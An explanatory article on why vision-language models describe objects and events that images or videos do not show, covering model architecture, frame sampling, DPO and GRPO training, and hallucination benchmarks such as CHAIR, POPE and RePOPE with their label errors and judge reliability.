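# Why vision-language models invent objects and lose track of time, and how training and measurement address it

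## What a vision-language model does with images and video

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images or video frames as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read figures off charts and answer questions about recordings. The answers are usually fluent, but some describe things that the image or video does not show, which researchers call hallucination. For example, a model may mention a cat in a picture that has none, or report two events in a video in the wrong order. Such errors do the most harm when someone acts on the description without checking the picture. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) lists robotics and medical imaging among the fields at risk.

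### From an image to text

Most open models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of closed systems such as Google's Gemini disclose few design details. Public knowledge of the design therefore comes mainly from open models.

The vision encoder in a vision-language model is usually a transformer, a neural network that processes a sequence of vectors and updates each one using the others. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer can classify images very well when its input is a sequence of image patches. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an image of height h and width w is cut into hw/p² square patches of side p, and each patch is flattened into a list of cp² numbers,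 where c is the number of colour channels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, therefore becomes 196 lists of 768 numbers each. The encoder multiplies each list by a learned matrix and adds a vector that marks the patch's position, because the sequence alone would not distinguish the top left corner from the bottom right. After many layers, it outputs one vector per patch, which also carries information from the rest of the picture.

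The projector converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. The language model works with one vector for each token, which in text is a word or part of a word. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the projector is a small two-layer network that compresses each 2-by-2 block of neighbouring vectors into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). It would reduce the dog photograph's 14-by-14 grid to 49 visual tokens.

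Wu and colleagues describe other designs. Some projectors use learned queries to extract a fixed number of tokens, whatever the size of the input. In other models, the language layers use the visual features at selected depths. Stronger compression saves computation, but it can erase small objects before the language model generates any text.

The Qwen team started with a language model already trained on text and a vision encoder already trained on images. They froze both and trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar data. They then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion tokens. Because the language model was trained on text first, it already had strong predictions about which words follow which when training with images began. What the model predicts from text alone, before it uses the image, is called its language prior.

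To answer a question, the language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the question in one sequence. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. *VideoLatent* (2026) writes the probability of a whole answer as a product with one factor per token:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | image, question) × P(token 2 | image, question, token 1) × P(token 3 | image, question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

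The vertical bar means "given". Every factor depends on both the image and the text already written. After "A brown dog is asleep on a", the word "sofa" may get a high probability because the visual tokens represent a sofa, or because sleeping dogs and sofas often appear together in text. The probability alone does not show which. Grounding is the extent to which a model's output depends on what the image or video shows, and a model can give a correct answer with very little of it. A wrong word stays in the sequence and influences every later token.

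### From a video to text

A video can produce far more tokens than a single image. One minute at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames, or 88,200 tokens at 49 tokens per frame. Three minutes would overflow a context window of 256K tokens, the size Qwen3-VL offers. The context window is the maximum length of the sequence that the language model can process, and it must also hold the question and the answer.

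Developers therefore keep only a sample of the frames. They can take frames at a fixed rate, say one per second, or spread a fixed number evenly over the video. The model in *Penguin-VL* (2026) switches to evenly spaced frames once a video exceeds its frame limit. Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, used at most 16 frames for the model VideoChat2, 64 for LLaVA-Video and 100 for LongVU. With 16 frames, the model gets one about every four seconds in a one-minute clip, and one every 3 minutes and 45 seconds in an hour-long recording. The encoder receives nothing that happens entirely between two sampled frames.

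Within a fixed token budget, using more frames also means less detail in each. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives the budgets for successive stages of training: 24,000 video tokens for clips of up to 15 seconds, 64,000 for videos of up to 15 minutes and 180,000 for videos of up to two hours. At the maximum lengths, this is about 1,600 tokens per second for the short clips and 25 for the two-hour videos.

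The encoder can treat the sampled frames separately or jointly. Keye-VL-2.0 encodes each frame as an independent image, so the language model has to work out motion by comparing frames. *TimeLens* (2025) explains that Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, merges every two consecutive frames when it turns patches into vectors, so that one vector covers the same spot at two moments. VideoChat2 has an encoder made for video.

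Projectors also differ in how they handle time. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) compares projectors that pool features over time with projectors that compress only the spatial dimensions. The latter preserve the order of the visual evidence but lose some spatial detail.

Finally, the language model needs the time of each frame. Many models number the frames, but *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) points out that these numbers depend on the sampling rate. If the first frame is number 0, the frame at two seconds is number 2 at one frame per second and number 8 at four frames per second. Absolute timestamps remove this dependence.

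The Qwen team first built absolute time into the position codes of Qwen2.5-VL. They report that long videos produced very large and widely spaced position numbers, which hurt the model's understanding of long stretches of time. The scheme also needed training videos sampled at many different frame rates, which raised the cost of the data. In Qwen3-VL, they instead put a short text timestamp, such as `<3.0 seconds>`, before each group of frames. Keye-VL-2.0 does much the same for each frame. *TimeLens* tries these methods along with a third, which paints the time in red digits onto the corner of the picture.

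From here on, the model generates its answer as it does for a single image, one token at a time. The visual tokens of all the frames replace those of the photograph.

### Object hallucination and temporal hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it was first used in a positive sense. A program "hallucinated" plausible detail to sharpen a blurred image or fill a gap. In research on generated text, the word now means content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. The opposite is faithfulness, which for a vision-language model is the degree to which the image or video supports every claim in a response.

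A claim can be true without being faithful to its source. "Dogs descend from wolves" is true, but the photograph of the dog on the sofa does not support it. Ji and colleagues divide unfaithful claims into those that contradict the source and those that nobody can check against it. "The sofa is red" contradicts the photograph. "The dog is called Rex" might be correct, but nobody can tell from the photograph.

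Object hallucination is a claim about an object, attribute or relation that the image does not support. Temporal hallucination is a claim about the order, duration, repetition or continuity of events that the video does not support. The examples below use the photograph of the dog and an imaginary one-minute clip. In the clip, a woman in a red coat cracks two eggs into a bowl, stirs for five seconds and leaves the kitchen. Another woman, in a blue coat, then comes in and washes the bowl.

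| Hallucination | What the claim gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object: existence | whether a thing is there | "A cat lies next to the dog." |
| Object: attribute | a property of a thing that is there | "The dog is black." |
| Object: relation | how two things stand to each other | "The dog is asleep under the sofa." |
| Temporal: order | which event came first | "She stirs, and then she cracks the eggs." |
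| Temporal: duration | how long an event lasted | "She stirs for most of the clip." |
| Temporal: repetition | how often an event happened | "She cracks three eggs." |
| Temporal: continuity | whether a person or scene is still the same one | "The woman who cracked the eggs washes the bowl." |

Definitions vary slightly. Zhou and colleagues, for example, also count the omission of essential features as object hallucination. Treating omissions separately is more useful, because a caption that leaves out the sofa makes no false claim, and a model can avoid false claims by writing less.

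*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes video events that a model distorts from events that it fabricates. Suppose a model writes that a person stands up. If the video shows the person sitting down, the model has reversed a real change of posture. If the person never changes posture, the model has invented the event, perhaps based on what usually happens in such a scene. The four temporal types in the table are distortions, while an invented event is more like the invented cat.

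A response has temporal coherence when it keeps objects, their identities and the order of events consistent with the video from beginning to end. A long description can go wrong here even if each sentence fits some part of the recording, as when the two women in the kitchen become one. (Researchers who work on video generation use the same phrase for smooth transitions between neighbouring frames, which is a different property.)

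### KL divergence

Several remedies for hallucination train the model further, which can damage what it already does well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy from before the training, called the reference model, and measure how far the new model has moved from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes, in this case the possible next tokens.

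The divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is

KL(p, q) = sum over all outcomes of p(outcome) × log [ p(outcome) / q(outcome) ].

This quantity is the sum, over all outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the outcome's probability under p. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

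Suppose the text so far reads "The dog is asleep on the", and suppose for simplicity that only three words can follow. The reference model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.7, "bed" 0.2 and "rug" 0.1. After training, the new model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence from reference to new has three terms:

- sofa: 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.5) ≈ 0.236
- bed: 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.3) ≈ −0.081
- rug: 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.2) ≈ −0.069

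The sum is about 0.085 nats. Individual terms can be negative even though the total cannot. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result, so anyone who uses the measure as a penalty has to choose a direction.

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Sarkar and Etemad compute the divergence over all of them at each position in a response, then add up the values. When this sum is used as a training loss, it is called a token-wise KL penalty.

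### Two training schemes: DPO and GRPO

After training a model on worked examples to follow instructions, developers often train it again on judgements of its answers. Wu and colleagues caution that this second stage improves faithfulness only as far as the judgements separate grounded answers from fluent but unsupported ones. Two schemes of this kind are the most common in work on hallucination.

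Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from preference pairs. A pair consists of two responses to the same input, one marked better than the other. Sarkar and Etemad restate the objective in two steps. Each response first gets a score:

score(response) = β × log [ probability under the new model / probability under the reference model ]

The score is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was, and negative if less likely. The constant β sets how strongly the objective ties the new model to the reference. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then

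loss = −log σ( score of the better response − score of the worse response ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Before training the two models are identical, both scores are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.693. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one. With β at 0.1 the difference in scores is about 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626.

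As given earlier, the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each token. If the two responses differ only in that one says "brown dog" and the other "black dog", DPO still scores every other word along with the color.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no prepared pairs. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each and adjusts itself to earn more. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*, set out the standard version. For each input the model samples a group of responses, called rollouts. A reward function scores each rollout, for instance by comparing it with a reference caption. Each rollout then gets an advantage, which expresses how much better it scored than the others in its group:

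advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four captions of the dog photograph earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the tokens of the first caption more likely and those of the last less likely. If all four captions earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Keye-VL-2.0's training, which uses a close relative of GRPO, filters out such groups.

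Two brakes keep each update small. GRPO compares a token's probability under the model in training with its probability under the version that sampled the rollouts. Once the ratio has moved beyond a set range in the direction that the advantage favours, the objective offers no further gain. Kim and colleagues set the range at 20 per cent either way. The objective also subtracts a KL penalty at each token, measured against the fixed reference model. In plain words, GRPO maximises

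the average over all rollouts and their tokens of [ advantage × limited probability ratio − β × KL penalty ].

Here β sets the weight of the penalty. The advantage has no token index, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the best of the four captions describes the dog and the sofa correctly but adds a cat that isn't in the image, the words about the cat also receive +1.41, and training makes them more likely along with the rest.

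## Measuring faithfulness to a still image

Researchers measure hallucination about still images either by letting a model write freely and checking what it wrote, or by asking it questions whose answers they already know. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, no measure has become the standard, and researchers now report several side by side. This is sensible because the same model can rank near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another.

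### CHAIR: counting absent objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It relies on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose annotators marked the objects belonging to 80 classes. A program extracts the objects that a caption mentions and looks each one up in the annotations. This gives two figures, one per object and one per caption:

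CHAIR_i = mentioned objects that are absent / all mentioned objects

CHAIR_s = captions that mention at least one absent object / all captions

Lower is better for both. The original definition of CHAIR_s counts sentences, but later papers usually count whole captions.

Suppose a model describes the photograph of the dog and names eight objects: a dog, a sofa, a television, a remote control, a book, a potted plant, a cat and a cup. The cat and the cup are not in the photograph, so CHAIR_i for this caption is 2/8, or 25%. For CHAIR_s, the caption counts as one with a hallucination, whether it names one absent object or several. In the standard protocol, which *Focus Matters* (2026) describes, the model captions 500 MSCOCO images in response to the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." If 100 of the 500 captions mention something absent, CHAIR_s is 20%.

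The measured hallucination rate depends on which objects count as present in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues combined the object labels with human-written captions for the same photographs. Using either source alone made the hallucination rates too high, because each misses objects that the other includes.

CHAIR ignores attributes and relations, so a caption about a black dog asleep under the sofa gets a perfect score. It also ignores omissions, so "A dog on a sofa" has a CHAIR of zero although it leaves out four of the six objects in the image. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) warns that a model can reach a low CHAIR just by writing overly cautious captions.

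Longer captions raise CHAIR_s even when the model's error rate per object stays the same. If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being absent from the image, independently of the others, CHAIR_i is about 5% at any caption length. But CHAIR_s rises from 19% for captions that mention 4 objects to 54% for captions that mention 15, because it counts every caption with at least one absent object.

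Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, a paper on a training method for reducing hallucination, published both figures together with the average length of the responses. The models are from 2023, but they show the effect well:

| Model | CHAIR_i (%) | CHAIR_s (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 2.4 | 3.8 | 45.6 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 2.7 | 4.0 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF-7B | 4.6 | 7.0 | 58.8 |
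| LLaVA-13B | 10.3 | 19.8 | 121.0 |
| LLaVA-7B | 9.1 | 22.0 | 216.0 |
| LLaVA-RLHF-13B | 7.7 | 20.3 | 413.8 |

The two InstructBLIP models have the best CHAIR scores and the shortest responses, and Jing and Du suggest that the short responses partly explain the scores. Length probably isn't the full explanation, since LLaVA-RLHF-7B writes only slightly more than InstructBLIP-7B but has a CHAIR_i almost twice as high.

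LLaVA-RLHF is LLaVA after reinforcement learning on human preferences. At 13B parameters, it names absent objects less often than the original (7.7% against 10.3%), but its CHAIR_s is slightly worse. Its responses are more than three times as long, so each one has more chances to contain an error.

### POPE: yes-or-no questions

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, criticised CHAIR for being sensitive to the wording of the instruction and biased towards short captions. They proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a test that asks about objects directly, with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?"

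Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, describe how the most common version works. It uses 500 MSCOCO images, each with at least three annotated objects. Every image comes with six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three variants, which share the same images and the same questions about present objects. They differ in the choice of absent ones:

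- Random: any three objects that are not annotated for the image.
- Popular: the three objects that are most frequent in the whole collection but absent from this image.
- Adversarial: the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in this image.

For the image of the dog on the sofa, the random variant might include a question about an aeroplane, the popular one a question about a person, and the adversarial one a question about a cat. Each variant has 3,000 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". Many papers, including *VIGOR* (2026), repeat the test on images from two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, which makes nine sets of questions.

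A simple program can score the answers, so POPE needs no model as judge. Papers usually give the accuracy and the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of present objects to which the model says "yes":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half the objects asked about are in the image, a model that always outputs "yes" has 50% accuracy and 50% precision. Its recall is 100% because it never misses an object that is present, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. A model that always outputs "no" has the same accuracy but an F1 of zero.

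In Jing and Du's results, the original LLaVA-7B answered "yes" 99.2% of the time over all three variants. On the random variant, its accuracy was 50.4% and its F1 was 66.6%. That F1 is almost no evidence of whether the model used the image, although a score in the high sixties looks like a mediocre but real result. In the same comparison, mPLUG-Owl-7B answered "yes" 97.6% of the time and had an overall F1 of 67.2%. The F1 should therefore always appear with the share of "yes" answers.

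It is also unclear how well yes-or-no questions predict what a model does when it writes freely. A model may correctly answer that an image contains no cat, then mention one several sentences into a description. Jing and Du use this difference in their method by having a vision-language model check claims one at a time, since they reason that short verdicts are less prone to hallucination than long text.

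Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models on UniHall, a benchmark of 900 yes-or-no questions and 1,270 open-ended ones. Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated on 23.4% of the yes-or-no questions and 39.3% of the open-ended ones, and LLaVA-v1.6-34B on 31.9% and 58.2%. The two formats use different questions, so the gap is only suggestive evidence that POPE makes models look more faithful than they are.

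### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its correct answers from the MSCOCO annotations, some of which are wrong. *RePOPE* is a corrected version of POPE, for which two people re-examined all 500 images and agreed on a label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. They found that 9.3% of the official "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the official "no" answers.

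Most of the wrong "yes" labels come from the original annotators mistaking one object for a similar one, such as a scooter for a motorcycle or parsley for broccoli. The wrong "no" labels are mostly for things that are easy to miss, such as people in the background or a thin strip of carrot in a coleslaw. In the ambiguous cases, the answer depends on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

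These error rates are large compared with the differences between models. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 open models, whose F1 scores on the original labels, averaged over the three variants, ranged from 85.7% to 90.1%, a gap of 4.4 points. When they corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous questions, the ranking changed considerably. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second.

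Wrong "yes" labels reward models that say "yes" easily. If the annotations list a laptop in an image that shows only a mouse and a keyboard, a model that agrees scores higher on that question than a more careful model that says "no". InternVL2.5-78B said "yes" to 43.7% of the original questions, and InternVL2.5-26B to 54.0%. On the original labels, the larger model appeared to miss 254 of the 1,500 objects labeled as present. After the labels were corrected, only about 78 of these misses remained. In most of the other cases, the object was absent or its presence was open to dispute.

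After the label correction, the number of false "yes" answers on the random variant almost doubled for most models. For InternVL2.5-26B, it rose from 60 to 111. Many of these errors had counted as correct answers under the original labels. Neuhaus and Hein conclude that the absent objects in this variant are now too easy for it to measure hallucination reliably.

*Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) introduced POPE-R, a corrected version of the POPE benchmark, after finding errors such as a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a television. POPE-R also leaves out cases that people could not settle, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table.

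Many papers still use the original POPE, so a lead of one or two points on it is weak evidence that one model hallucinates less than another. CHAIR uses annotations from the same collection, so it presumably has some of the same errors. The captions that Rohrbach and colleagues added may include some of the objects missing from the annotations, but they can't correct wrong labels.

### Coverage and atomic facts: AMBER and FaithScore

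AMBER, a benchmark from 2023, measures omissions as well as hallucinations. It includes yes-or-no questions, scored by accuracy and F1, and images for the model to describe. For the descriptions, researchers report CHAIR and the share of responses that contain a hallucination. They also report coverage, the share of the annotated objects that the response mentions.

The photograph in the example above contains six objects: the dog, the sofa, the television, the remote control, the book and the plant. The long caption names all six and adds the cat and the cup, so its coverage is 100% and its CHAIR_i is 25%. The short caption, "A dog on a sofa", has a coverage of 33% and a CHAIR_i of zero. Which caption is better depends on the use. Someone checking whether a room is empty will mind missing objects more, while someone writing a medical report will probably mind invented ones more.

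Some papers merge the hallucination and coverage figures. *RVSD* (2026), for instance, reports a single AMBER score that rises with coverage and falls with hallucination. A merged score makes models easier to rank, but it hides whether a method removed false claims or made the model describe more. Separate figures are more useful for judging a training method because they show whether coverage fell along with CHAIR, which would mean that the model had partly learned to say less.

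FaithScore, also from 2023, works without a fixed list of objects. It splits a response into atomic facts, the smallest claims that can be true or false on their own, and checks each of them against the image. "A brown dog is asleep under a red sofa" contains six:

- there is a dog
- there is a sofa
- the dog is brown
- the dog is asleep
- the sofa is red
- the dog is under the sofa

The last two are false, so the score is 4/6, or 67%. CHAIR would find nothing wrong with the sentence.

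Jing and Du label training data with the same kind of procedure, much of which depends on other models. ChatGPT splits each part of a response into facts about objects' existence, attributes and relations. LLaVA-1.5, itself a vision-language model, then receives the image and one fact at a time and checks whether they agree. An error in either step changes the score. If LLaVA-1.5 makes the same mistake as the model under test, for instance reporting a television because the room has a sofa, it may confirm the false claim.

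Like CHAIR, FaithScore measures precision but not how much of the image the response covers. InstructBLIP, which gives short answers, also has the best FaithScore in Jing and Du's comparison, with 93.6% for the 7B model and 94.1% for the 13B model, against 88.9% for LLaVA-7B. Adding obvious facts can also raise the score. If the sentence about the dog also mentioned that the dog has ears, the score would rise from 4/6 to 5/7 with both errors still in place.

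### MMHal-Bench and the reliability of judges

In MMHal-Bench, a model answers open-ended questions about images, and GPT-4 rates each answer for how informative it is and whether it contains a hallucination. Papers report the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the share of answers with a hallucination. The questions cover attributes, counting and spatial relations, among other things. Some have a false premise, such as a question about the colour of the cat in a photograph that has no cat. Jing and Du report that the original LLaVA-7B averaged 0.00 on questions about objects that are not in the image, as one would expect from a model that answers "yes" to nearly every question on POPE.

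The measures give conflicting results for other models. InstructBLIP-7B, with the best CHAIR in the table above, hallucinated in 58% of its MMHal-Bench answers. MiniGPT-4-7B hallucinated in only 24%, the lowest rate in the comparison, but had a CHAIR_i of 9.4% and the worst FaithScore, 63.9%. The tasks differ, and a model may be good at answering questions but poor at long descriptions. Still, a paper that reported only one of these measures could make either model look more faithful.

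The method also depends on how well the judge recognises hallucinations. *HalluScope* (2026) tested this on responses in which the errors were already marked. Gemini 3 Flash had an average F1 of 59.3% over four data sets, compared with 58.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 52.2% for GPT-4o and 52.1% for GPT-5. On M-HalDetect, a set of image descriptions in which human annotators had marked the errors, the scores ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4o to 48.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 did no better on average than the much older GPT-4o, so a newer judge is not automatically better. Finding every error is harder than grading a whole answer, so these figures don't translate into an error rate for MMHal-Bench, but they suggest caution about small differences in any score that comes from a judge.

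The length of a response can also affect its score. Zhou, Song and colleagues scored the same responses in several ways. Their simplest measure gives each whole answer a verdict, partly with a GPT judge and partly by comparing it with known wrong answers. Gemini models scored worse than GPT models on this measure, apparently because they write more, which gives more chances for a match. When the researchers split the responses into single claims and checked each one, Gemini did not seem much more prone to invention. The same effect separates CHAIR_s from CHAIR_i.

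To test judges, researchers need responses with known errors, and they usually take them from existing models. Such test sets become outdated quickly because newer models may make different errors. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, asked whether people could write the errors instead. Their data set, SHEEP, has 18,400 responses from five vision-language models and 1,600 human-written ones, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Writers produced 400 answers, each with a deliberate mistake, such as a wrong count or a misread sign. The researchers machine-translated each answer into the other three languages and corrected the translations. For nearly all items, three annotators independently marked the words they considered hallucinated.

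The annotators agreed most on the human-written answers and least on randomly chosen model responses. Part of the reason is surely that the writers inserted one clear mistake at a time. Model responses often contain vaguer errors, and people disagree about where these begin or whether they are errors.

Mickus and colleagues then used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, as a judge to label each response with one of five types of error or "none". They counted a label as correct if at least one annotator had chosen the same one. Even by this lenient standard, Gemma 3 was right on only 66% of the human-written items and on 46% to 57% of the responses from each of the five models. When it was used earlier to select responses for annotation, it raised many false alarms. It also missed many of the hallucinations that annotators found in the random sample.

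Human-written items therefore overstate how well a judge does on real responses, but they seem more useful for comparing judges. The researchers ran ten models as judges and correlated their scores on the human-written items with their scores on the responses of each of the five models. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, about as high as those between scores on one model's responses and scores on another's, and often higher. Mickus and colleagues note that they tested only a few detection methods and that a broader trial is still under way.

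### Scores of recent models

POPE no longer separates good models well. Many of the open models that Neuhaus and Hein tested in 2025 were right about more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects, and correcting the labels did little to change this. They recommend adding a harder test such as DASH-B, which has the same format but more difficult absent objects.

HallusionBench, from 2024, is one of the older tests that developers still report. It has 346 images and 1,129 questions, which *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes as organised in control groups. *ESC* (2026) explains that some questions come with an original image, some with an edited version, and others with no image. For example, a model might be asked the same question about a well-known chart as published and with two bars swapped. A model that answers from memory will give the same answer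 both times and get one wrong. In the original evaluation, GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available vision model, had 31.4% accuracy on question pairs, and every other model stayed below 16%.

Scores have risen since then, but it is uncertain by how much, because the HallusionBench figures below may be counted differently from GPT-4V's 31.4%. The Qwen team published these figures with its model Qwen3.5. The other column shows results from WorldVQA, a test by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in which a model has to name exactly what a picture shows, such as the breed of a dog. The Decoder reported those results in *best multimodal models still cant crack 50 percent*.

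| Model | HallusionBench | WorldVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.8 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.1 | 36.8 |

These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones. Both tests also involve a company with a stake in the results. Qwen compiled the first column, which its own model leads, and Moonshot AI makes Kimi.

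The six HallusionBench scores lie within 7.3 points of each other. Model size also makes little difference. In Qwen's figures for smaller models, Qwen3.5-27B scores 70.0 with less than a tenth of the largest model's parameters. HallusionBench isn't saturated like POPE, since even the best model loses more than a quarter of the points, but it does little to show which leading model is the most faithful. WorldVQA scores differ much more between models, but the benchmark tests knowledge as well as sight. A model can fail a question about a dog's breed even if it correctly identifies the animal as a dog.

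Questions about several images at once are also still hard. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models, whose average accuracy was 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 64.4% and GPT-5 63.1%. The best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, reached 49.1%.

On UniHall, newer models sometimes did worse than their predecessors. GPT-5.2 hallucinated more often than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Qwen3-VL-8B had an overall hallucination rate of 32.7%, against 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a rate of 14.0% against 9.5% on questions about whether an object exists. Zhou, Song and colleagues suspect that training for longer reasoning weakens the link between a model's answers and the image. Their results can't establish this, because successive models differ in many other ways. UniHall also covers more than false descriptions of images. The largest part of the difference between the two Qwen models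 comes from questions about following instructions, including some that a model should refuse.

The same researchers built a test that changes as it runs, so that models cannot saturate it as they did POPE. A program rewrites the questions and images, for example by adding irrelevant text or a distracting background, and keeps the changes that lead to more hallucinations. Hallucination rates rose considerably, but the rewritten prompts were on average about 17 times as long as the originals, so the test measures resistance to clutter as well as faithfulness.

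A model can score well without using the image. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images but withheld the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested still confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, without mentioning that the image was missing. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that such answers are often correct. A benchmark whose questions a model can answer this way will overstate the model's grounding, and running the same questions without the images shows how large the overstatement is.

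## Why models name objects that are not in the picture

A model that describes an image it never received can rely only on the question and on what it learned in training about likely scenes. Those expectations also influence its answers when it does receive an image, and most explanations of object hallucination involve them. Other proposed causes are the vision encoder, the training data, the wording of the question and the way the model spreads its attention. Much of the evidence is correlational, showing that some property is more common among invented objects than among real ones. Researchers can use a correlation to flag suspicious words, but to identify a cause, they have to change the property and see whether the hallucinations change too.

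### Objects that often appear together

If sofas and televisions appear together in thousands of training captions, a model that has written "sofa" in a new caption is more likely to write "television" later in it, whether or not the picture shows one.

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure this effect with a co-occurrence score. They pair each hallucinated object in a description with every other object in the same description and add up, over all pairs,

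co-occurrence of A and B = descriptions that mention both / (descriptions that mention A + descriptions that mention B)

Suppose a caption of the dog photograph invents a cat. If 400 descriptions in the collection mention a cat, 600 mention a sofa and 100 mention both, the pair contributes 100/(400 + 600), or 0.1. Two objects that always appear together would contribute 0.5, the maximum.

MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, wrote the captions for 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. Captions with hallucinations scored higher than captions without them, but the published formula adds up values only for hallucinated objects, so a caption with none scores zero by definition. A fairer test would compare invented objects with real ones.

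Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which uses a much simplified captioner with two objects, such as grass and sky. The image and the text so far produce a list of features for each object. These features vary randomly around one average if the object is present and around the opposite average if it is absent. From the training data, the captioner learns a list of weights for each object. It names the second object if this score is positive:

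score of object 2 = (features 1 · weights 1) + (features 2 · weights 2)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first term carries over information from the first object, so strong evidence of grass can push the score for sky above zero even when the image shows no sky. The theorem states that the captioner makes fewer errors on the second object if the two objects appear together less often in its training data.

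This is a clear model of the mechanism, but the proof does not support the theorem. Let ρ be the share of training samples that contain both objects, N the number of samples, d the number of features and m the sum of the squared lengths of the two averages. The error in the published proof then simplifies to

error ≈ Φ( −m / √(m + 2d / (ρN)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises with the number in the brackets. A larger ρ makes the square root smaller and the number in the brackets more negative, so the error falls. The theorem needs it to rise. The formula also covers only images in which both objects are present or both are absent, which leaves out grass without sky.

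Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *When Prompts Override Vision*. They asked models about different kinds of absent object in the same images. For each image in two sets of 3,000 from MSCOCO, they chose one object that was present, a random absent one and a plausible absent one. To find the plausible one, they ranked objects by how much more often than chance they appear with the things in the image, and took the highest-ranked object that was missing. For a baseball scene, the three objects were a bat, a statue and a baseball cap. A fourth question assumed the plausible object was present: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" The table gives the share of correct answers for the first set, whose candidate objects came from the MSCOCO annotations. In the last column, an answer is correct if it rejects the false assumption.

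| Model | Present object (%) | Random absent object (%) | Plausible absent object (%) | False assumption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Every model scored 11 to 37 points lower on plausible absent objects than on random ones. The images and the form of the question were the same, so the difference has to come from the choice of object.

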